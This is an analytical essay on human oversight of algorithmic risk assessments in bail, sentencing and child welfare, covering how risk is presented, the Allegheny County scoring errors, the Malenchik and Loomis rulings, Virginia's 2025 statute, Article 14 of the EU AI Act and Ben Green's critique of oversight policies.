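Courts can state the same risk as a category ("high risk"), a percentage (20%) or a frequency (20 out of 100 similar people). These are equivalent if the category has a known rate, but according to Garrett and Monahan's review, many experiments have found that people perceive a risk differently when it is stated as a frequency instead of a percentage. Most of this research concerns medicine or the confinement of people thought to be dangerous because of mental illness, and much less concerns criminal sentencing.

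In 2014, Stephanie Evans and Karen Salekin asked judges about expert evidence in hearings on whether to commit someone to hospital. The judges gave frequencies and percentages the same weight, but thought categories did more to prove the point. Judges in the criminal courts also tend to prefer categories.

Categories reveal less about error than the other formats do, though the preference for them is understandable because they are quick to use and sound like conclusions. "High risk" can describe very different chances of missing court. Under Virginia's old pretrial tool, 6.6% of supervised defendants with a High rating missed court. In the state's 2023 data, 40.4% of released people with the PSA's top score for missing court faced a charge for doing so. The samples and definitions differ, but a judge who learned what "high" meant from the first tool would badly misjudge the risk under the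 second.

A percentage is better because, if the tool is well calibrated, it also gives the error rate. A judge who hears that 24.5% of people like this defendant fail can work out that 75.5% don't. Some courts require a general warning that scores can be inaccurate, but this doesn't show how often a tool is wrong, since the same warning applies to a tool that is wrong one time in 20 and to one that is wrong three times in four. Even a percentage doesn't show how many people fail without a High rating, as 1,363 people in the first table did.

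Labels can also mislead users about why someone is a risk. Sawyer summarises a 2018 paper in which Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin partly reconstructed the violence score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret. They attributed about 60% of the score to age, and 18-year-olds scored twice as high on average as 40-year-olds. A judge who sees only "high risk of violence" beside a teenager's name may think it describes his character. The judge might then punish him more harshly for being young, despite having meant to treat youth as a reason for mercy.

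This argument is about what could happen. Virginia's judges were lenient towards young people with high scores, so they can't have taken the scores entirely at face value. But their worksheets list the points for age, so a judge can see how much age added to a high score, which a COMPAS label doesn't show.

More information might help judges if they read it. Garrett and Monahan cite a survey by Pennsylvania's sentencing commission in which judges, lawyers and probation officers found risk information easiest to interpret when they received all of it, and preferred tables to graphs. But only 200 of the 962 people invited replied, and they were probably the ones most interested in the subject. Evidence on whether charts improve decisions in criminal cases is inconclusive.

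From 2013, members of Pennsylvania's parole board received machine-learning forecasts about prisoners along with a measure of each forecast's reliability. This was more than most courts get, and close to what someone would need to oversee such a tool. According to Garrett and Monahan, Richard Berk's 2017 evaluation found that the board released about the same proportion of prisoners with this information as without it. The board may have ignored the forecasts, or it may already have been using the same facts. It may also have released different people, which the overall rate would not show. Even so, the case is a reason not to assume that reporting a forecast's reliability will change decisions.

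### Judging accuracy, one's own and the tool's

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen's companion to their experiment on race and risk scores, tested whether people can judge a tool's accuracy. Green and Chen again recruited people online and asked them to make predictions about pretrial release and loans with the help of a risk assessment. They varied how they presented the assessment to different participants.

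Some ways of presenting the tool improved people's predictions. But under every one, participants could not effectively judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the tool's, and they did not adjust how much they relied on the tool according to how well it performed. So a tool can make its users more accurate without making them better at supervising it, and a court that measured only the quality of decisions would miss this.

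The participants were not judges, and a judge who has set bail for 20 years might be better at telling how often a tool is wrong. That depends on getting useful feedback, and bail decisions provide very little. Suppose a judge releases 60 defendants rated High in a year, and their true failure rate is 24.5%. She should expect about 15 failures, but chance could easily produce as few as eight or as many as 21. Even with perfect records, she could conclude only that the rate is between about 14% and 36%. She would have about four missed court dates to learn from.

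Real judges don't have complete records of what defendants do after release. A defendant who misses court may come back before a different judge, and one who attends every hearing gives the judge no reason to remember his score. But a released defendant who commits a serious crime may be on the front page. So judges are more likely to remember a few vivid cases than to learn how often the scores are wrong.

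*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes between diagnosing something that is already true and forecasting how people will behave. Much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnosis by pilots, doctors and plant operators. A pilot who doubts an engine fire warning, for example, can check other instruments. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of behaviour, which nobody can check at the time and which even the best possible forecaster will often get wrong.

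A risk score involves both kinds of task. A judge with the file can check whether the officer added up the points correctly. If the form lists two violent convictions and the record contains none, anyone can see why the score is wrong. But the judge cannot check whether the defendant will come to court, because that has not happened yet. A man whose High rating was calculated correctly may still attend every hearing, even though the file contained no error for the judge to find.

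### The miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

De-Arteaga and colleagues were able to study the first kind of error because of a fault in the tool that scores calls for Allegheny County's child welfare workers. The county brought in the tool in August 2016. For every child in a case, it estimates the risk that the county will place the child outside the home and the risk that somebody will call about the child again. It turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score of any child. If any child scores 18 or more for placement, the tool marks the call as a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

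The county later learned that the tool had been calculating some of its inputs wrongly because database queries were returning zeros instead of a family's records. Some other inputs changed for a legitimate reason, such as a different adult turning out to be the suspected abuser. Most of the scores that workers saw were still right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to change whether the tool marked an investigation as mandatory.

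De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed markedly after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. This is some of the best evidence from real cases that a person can protect the public from a faulty score.

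It is weaker evidence that the workers knew the scores were faulty. Suppose a query misses the records of a mother's past involvement with the county, and the tool shows a 9 instead of a 17. The worker has the caller's account and can open the same records the tool was supposed to use. If the call is alarming and the file is long, she will send an investigator. Her decision will agree with the correct score because she used much of the same information, and she may never have wondered whether the 9 was wrong. The result for the child is the same, but the workers' success depended on having the records and the time to read them. A bail judge with a five-minute hearing and a one-page summary may have neither.

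The fault also did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero still gives the right result for a family with no records, so wrong scores must have been more common among families with long histories. Calls about those families may differ from others in ways that affect workers' decisions. Workers were also never supposed to follow the score every time. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, they must also consider things such as how recently the county investigated the family, so a worker could override a score that she fully believed.

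Whatever the workers noticed, they couldn't have known how many scores were wrong. Somebody had to rerun the calculation for the whole caseload to find that out, and even that gave only the rate of miscalculation. A correctly calculated score of 17 can still belong to a family in which nothing bad was going to happen, and no worker could have learned how often this occurred by reading files more carefully.

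Officials in Maryland made mistakes in working out the sentences that the state's guidelines recommended to judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research which found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. If judges had been checking the arithmetic, they should have caught both kinds of mistake. Judges who already thought the guidelines were harsh would produce this pattern without checking anything.

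Nobody knows how common such mistakes are for most criminal risk tools. One test is to have two officers score the same person and see whether they agree. Garrett and Monahan quote a 2016 review of tools used in American prisons and probation services, in which Sarah Desmarais and colleagues found that only two of 53 studies reported the result of such a test.

### Public defenders and a sentence predictor

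People can also underrate a tool because they notice what it lacks. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (2026), Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, including Megan Stevenson, gave public defenders new software that predicted the sentence a client would receive, planning to measure its effect on sentencing. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, but they used the software too little for the effect to be measured.

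Abrams and colleagues gave the lawyers a prediction quiz and found that the algorithm predicted sentences more accurately than the lawyers did. In interviews, some lawyers said they distrusted the algorithm because it lacked some of the information they had. Others saw no reason to change the way they worked, or had ethical doubts about how the software was designed.

The complaint about missing information was true, and it might be decisive in a particular case. A lawyer who knows that the prosecutor has just agreed to drop the main charge should ignore a prediction made without that fact. But people with more information than the tool can still be less accurate in general, because they may give too much weight to the details that strike them most, as some bail judges did in the study by Angelova and colleagues.

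Abrams and colleagues can't say how the lawyers would have felt about the tool after months of regular use, because hardly any of them used it that long. Workflow may have mattered as much as distrust, since a busy lawyer will put off opening another program however accurate it is. The study is better evidence about why professionals don't start using a tool than about how they judge one they know well.

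Public defenders were unusually well placed to find out how accurate this tool was because they learn the sentence whenever a client is sentenced, whereas a bail judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done. A lawyer could fairly compare her own accuracy with the software's by writing down both predictions before each of her next 50 sentencings.

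## What the law expects of human oversight

Judges can seldom find out how often a risk score is wrong, but courts and legislatures have allowed the scores largely because a judge makes the final decision. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin set out this reasoning in 2010 and 2016, respectively, and lawmakers in Virginia and the European Union have since written versions of it into law.

### Malenchik v. State: the score as a supplement

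Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. A probation officer had given him 41 points on the LSI-R, a tool that covers criminal history, work, friends, attitudes and other parts of a person's life. That score put him in the high-risk category. The judge mentioned it when sentencing him to six years, two of them suspended, and Malenchik appealed.

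In the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), all five justices upheld Malenchik's sentence. The trial judge had given reasons for it other than the risk score, such as Malenchik's record and the fact that he was on probation at the time of the offence. The justices ruled that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, so a judge can't cite it as a reason for a longer or shorter sentence. They ruled this partly because the score depends on an officer's judgments, such as whether an area of someone's life shows "some room for improvement" or a strong need for it, and a judge who hears the evidence may disagree. The tool's manual also included a warning that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

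Judges may still use the score to decide whether to suspend all or part of a sentence, and what treatment or supervision to order. A score can therefore change how long someone spends in prison without officially affecting the length of the sentence. If the judge had suspended four of Malenchik's six years instead of two, his sentence would still have been six years, but he would have faced two years in prison instead of four.

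The rule also limits how a defendant can use a low score. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises a companion case, decided the same day, in which a defendant argued that the trial judge should have treated a fairly low LSI-R score as a mitigating circumstance. Under *Malenchik*, a low score is not a mitigating circumstance, though a defendant can cite it when asking for a suspended sentence.

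The Indiana Supreme Court left it to "the sound discernment and discretion of trial judges" to decide how much weight to give a score. It cited research on how well the tools predict reoffending, but none on how well judges use them.

### State v. Loomis: limits and warnings

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in custody followed by five under supervision.

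In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that using the score had denied him due process. He said that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that he had a right to be sentenced as an individual rather than as a member of a group, and that the tool took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It said Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 answers on it, including one that listed 12 earlier arrests. It accepted that a sentence determined by a score might not be individualised, but saw no such problem if the judge also weighed other factors. It found that counting sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on his sex.

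Checking the answers on the form protects a defendant against only some errors. If the 12 arrests on Loomis's form should have been 11, he could have corrected the number, but he couldn't have found out how much the extra arrest had added to his score.

The court did restrict how judges use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to lock someone up or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Yet the court allowed judges to use a low score to divert a person from prison, which is also a decision about whether to lock someone up. Perhaps it meant that a score may help a defendant but not hurt one. Virginia's experience suggests that this is difficult in practice. Its sentencing tool could recommend only leniency, but judges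 seem to have become harsher towards people who did not get that recommendation.

A judge can easily satisfy the rule about independent reasons, since most felony cases include a serious charge or a criminal record. Loomis's trial judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the supreme court accepted this as evidence that the score had carried little or no weight. The judge may have been right, but people, including bail judges, are often wrong about what influenced them. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a difference an appeal court could rarely detect from a transcript.

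Finally, the court ordered that any report containing a COMPAS score must list these limits and should carry five warnings.

| Warning | What a judge could do with it |
|---|---|
| The developer has not disclosed how the tool weighs factors or calculates scores | Check the answers, but not how much an error in them changed the score |
| Scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals | Avoid treating a high score as a fact about the person |
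| Some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk | Discount some scores, without knowing by how much |
| The tool uses a national sample, nobody has completed a check of it in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring | Trust the score less, without knowing whether it is too high or too low |
| The developer designed the tool for the corrections department, not for sentencing | Use the score mainly for treatment and supervision |

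The last warning is the most useful because it identifies a decision the score is suited to. From the others, a judge learns that the score may be wrong, but not how often. The warning about race is especially awkward because a judge might find no lawful way to act on it. Suppose a Black defendant and a white defendant both score 8 out of 10. According to the warning, the Black defendant's score may be too high, but a judge who lowered it because of race would be basing part of the sentence on race, which due process forbids.

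The court's opinion cites a review that put COMPAS's predictive validity between 0.50 and 0.73, and a 2010 California study in which the general reoffending scale reached 0.70 but the violence scale did not. If these figures are AUCs, as seems likely, 0.50 is no better than guessing. The court left the figures out of the warnings and said that it was not in a position to evaluate the research.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how the tool worked and got few answers, and a majority had refused to let the developer file a brief. Abrahamson wanted trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it. That record would show whether a judge had thought about them, but a trial judge with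 a list of warnings is unlikely to learn more about the formula than a supreme court could.

### Virginia's statute on AI tools

Virginia considered a stricter rule in 2025 and then dropped most of it. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), as introduced that January, dealt specifically with risk assessments in criminal justice and would have required officials to record each recommendation and their reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting it. WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) quotes the sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, as saying the bill was meant to prevent "over-reliance" on tools that are often biased and opaque.

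The House passed a version of House Bill 1642 that barred decisions based solely on a tool's output, according to a summary by VPAP (2025), a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics. The governor then proposed changes, which the House accepted by 96 votes to 0, according to BillSponsor's legislative tracking page, *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025). The law took effect on July 1, 2025.

The enacted text of *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (Code of Virginia, 2025) leaves decisions about bail, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole to the officials already responsible for them. It adds, "No such decision shall be made without the involvement of a human decision-maker." It also makes the use of a tool's recommendation or prediction subject to any objection the law permits, which seems to preserve existing objections without creating new ones.

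Despite its title, the statute probably covers a points checklist. It defines an AI-based tool as "any machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, including "decision support systems". The VPRAI, the PSA and the NVRA all appear to fit this definition. The main doubt is whether "machine-based" also describes "algorithm". If it does, a lawyer could argue that the law covers a checklist scored by computer but not one that an officer adds up by hand. That distinction would be odd, because the original bill was about risk assessments in general.

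The statute changes very little for judges who use these tools. Virginia's judges already made the final decision, and the statute sets no minimum for "involvement", so a magistrate who approves every recommendation at a glance complies with it, as does a judge who never reads one. The original bill would have done more by requiring judges to record a reason each time they rejected a recommendation. Researchers could then have started to distinguish judges who considered the advice from those who ignored it.

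### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's rule is more demanding, though it doesn't apply to American courts. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively, and the people who do the overseeing must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
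- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias"
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The duty to explain a system's limitations could be the most useful to a court. A developer could meet it by telling judges what share of people rated high risk later miss court, which is far more useful than saying that scores are sometimes inaccurate. But the article doesn't mention error rates, so a developer might offer only general warnings like those in *Loomis*.

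*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming automation bias in the legislation. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to make it possible for users to be aware of the bias, but a judge can be aware of it and still not know which scores to doubt. The article doesn't mention the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion. In Virginia, where judges refused most release recommendations, a reminder not to trust the tool too much could make them refuse more.

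For certain biometric identification systems, the article goes beyond awareness and requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border work. This makes sense for identification, because a second person can compare the faces. It would help less with a bail forecast, because two judges can't check whether a defendant will come to court any better than one can.

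The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The EU published the law postponing them in its official journal on July 24, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Article 14 now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, says one reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. By that month, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

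### Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules like these assume abilities people don't have. Green collected 41 laws, court rulings and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, seven require "meaningful" human input, and 14 stress human discretion, as *Malenchik* and *Loomis* do.

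A ban on solely automated decisions does little in a courtroom, where a judge already makes the decision, and elsewhere an agency can avoid it by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Virginia's statute, passed three years later, is open to the same criticism. The policies that stress discretion depend on people knowing when to disagree with a tool, and Green cites experiments in which they mostly didn't. None of the seven policies on "meaningful" input defines the word. They suggest that a person should be able to override the tool, understand it and avoid depending on it. But Green cites studies in which people kept over-relying on automation after training, and in which explanations made them trust wrong advice more.

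Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. If a score can only confirm a sentence the judge would have imposed anyway, there is no reason to use it, and if it is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them. This is a fair criticism of how the court defended Loomis's own sentence, but it is less fair to the whole ruling, which allows a score to influence matters such as drug testing and how often someone reports to an officer. A judge could have good independent reasons for either weekly or monthly reporting, and use the score to choose between them.

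Evidence published since 2022 is mixed on whether people usually make worse decisions when they override tools. The mid-Atlantic bail study supports the claim, but the Dane County trial does not. Green also relied on early findings that judges were harsher towards Black defendants than towards other defendants with the same risk level, including a Kentucky result that later analysis traced mostly to differences between counties.

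The other half of the argument is that human oversight lets the people who build or adopt a system blame those who use it. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet police leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief himself had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

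Judges are more powerful than detectives, so they are less likely to become scapegoats in this way. They may benefit from the arrangement, since the recommendation in Kentucky seems to have let them share the blame for lenient bail with the legislature. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can point to the score, and the agency can reply that the judge was free to ignore it.

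### Justifying a tool before using it

Green would require agencies to justify a tool before they adopt it, rather than remove the human and let the tool decide. The proposal would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the roles of person and tool would depend on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far tests show that the tool can be trusted.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
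|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly the tool | Mainly people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |

Sentencing belongs in the right-hand column. Green also requires a trustworthy tool to be transparent, and under that requirement a judge would have sentenced Loomis without COMPAS. Bail is harder to place. The law usually limits the judge to considering a couple of risks, which suggests less need for discretion, but Green argues that judges must balance other considerations in bail decisions too.

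Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted people to oversee a tool would have to show that they could do so. Green suggests testing their oversight in a laboratory with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use the tool, and monitoring it after adoption. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. The city council must discuss a department's report in public before voting on it.

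This would be a hard standard for courts to meet. Even 30 months of cases in the Dane County trial showed no significant improvement in outcomes, so the trial would not have justified using the PSA there. Virginia's sentencing tool would probably have failed too. Laboratory tests are quicker but less reliable. In the Dutch experiments on stereotypes, for instance, a bias found among ordinary participants did not appear among civil servants.

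The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the tool alone. A county that rejects a tool for lack of evidence goes back to judges working without one, and nobody has asked those judges to prove their accuracy. Green replies that the county can reform bail in other ways. That is true, but the county should ask for evidence for those reforms too.

### What discretion protects

The best argument for leaving the decision to a judge is that no tool can account for everything that matters. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that sentences also serve deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution, and quoted scholars who say that offenders should not get "more time than they morally deserve" because of their risk. Virginia's judges acted on this idea by sparing young defendants most of the extra punishment that the tool's scores implied.

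Discretion can also protect people from a tool's mistakes. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that the system had miscalculated, and Green acknowledges this as evidence against the general pattern.

Green argues that if a tool leaves out something essential to a decision, the agency should add it or stop using the tool. That seems too strict, because judges can make sensible use of a drug test even though it also leaves out almost everything relevant to a sentence. Green's more serious concern is that a score draws attention to risk and away from other aims. In simulated cases, judges, law students and lay people gave risk more weight when they saw a risk assessment, perhaps without noticing.

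However, the case for discretion mainly supports relying on judges, not giving them risk scores. A judge without a score can also show mercy to a 19-year-old. To justify giving judges the score, a court needs evidence that they decide better with it, and neither *Malenchik* nor *Loomis* provides any. The argument is also weaker at bail, where the law recognises fewer aims. Judges can also use their discretion against defendants, as Virginia's judges did when they incarcerated most of the people for whom the sentencing tool recommended an alternative.

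### Changes that might make oversight work

Courts could keep both the judge and the score but change how the two are combined. Green says it is an open empirical question whether this would help. Courts and agencies have already used some of the main ideas.

| Change | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Reasons for overrides | In force for bail in Kentucky from 2011; proposed and dropped in Virginia |
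| Feedback to judges on outcomes | Proposed by the researchers in the mid-Atlantic bail study |
| Probabilities in place of labels | Studied in experiments with judges; a parole board has received forecasts with a measure of reliability |
| Limits on who may override | Used by a child welfare agency |
| Independent monitoring | Carried out in court through the Dane County trial and outside studies in Virginia and Kentucky |

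**Reasons for overrides.** Lenient bail became more common in Kentucky after a law required judges to explain departures from the recommendation. The same law created the recommendation and made judges consider the risk level, so it is unclear how much requiring reasons mattered. Most of the Virginia judges who answered the 2017–18 survey expected written reasons to increase the use of alternatives to jail and prison, but this is only a prediction by judges the rule would affect.

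A rule that asks for reasons only when a judge departs from the tool makes following it easier, whether or not the tool is right. In Dane County, this could have led to more needless cash bail. Virginia's original bill avoided the problem by also requiring reasons for accepting a recommendation. This takes more time, but it gives judges less reason to follow the tool just to avoid writing an explanation.

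One judge's cases are too few to show how often a score is wrong, even with perfect records, but a court could pool cases from many judges. If 50 judges each released 60 people with a high rating in a year, and 24.5% failed, the range due to chance would be only about 23% to 26%, compared with 14% to 36% for one judge. Courts should be careful about what they report, because needless detentions never show up in the records, and a judge who receives a monthly list of failures may detain more people. Reporting how many released defendants succeeded would help to correct this.

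If risk reports gave a reliable percentage instead of a label, judges would know how often to expect the tool to be wrong. This might not change their decisions, since similar information hardly changed the share of prisoners that Pennsylvania's parole board released. Still, printing a percentage costs a court little, provided that somebody has checked it against local outcomes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that nobody had finished checking COMPAS this way in Wisconsin.

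**Limits on who may override.** Allegheny County's rule that a supervisor must approve some overrides didn't stop workers from departing from wrong scores. Applying it to judges would be much harder. If a Wisconsin judge could not depart from a score, the score would determine the outcome, which *Loomis* forbids. Virginia's statute requires the responsible official to make the decision, so a rule that let someone else veto a judge's override might conflict with it. Courts also can't easily reserve the power to override for their best judges, because the mid-Atlantic study could not reliably identify them.

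Green mentions a gentler alternative in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the tool's advice. In experiments, this has improved how people use algorithms. A court that kept the preliminary decisions would also learn how often the score changed a judge's mind, which Virginia's records can't show. Judges might stick to their first answer out of pride, so a court would need to test this approach.

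**Independent monitoring** has the strongest record of finding problems that the people using a tool could not see. It revealed that the sentencing tool had failed to reduce incarceration in Virginia, and it revealed how many scores were miscalculated in Allegheny County. Green also proposes that agencies track overrides for racial disparities, though the evidence from Kentucky shows that they would need to compare counties and judges before blaming prejudice.

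Monitoring does not improve decisions unless somebody acts on the results. Before the trial's results were available, Dane County decided to give commissioners the PSA in every eligible case, and no rule required it to wait. Under Green's proposal, the county would have needed evidence and public approval first.
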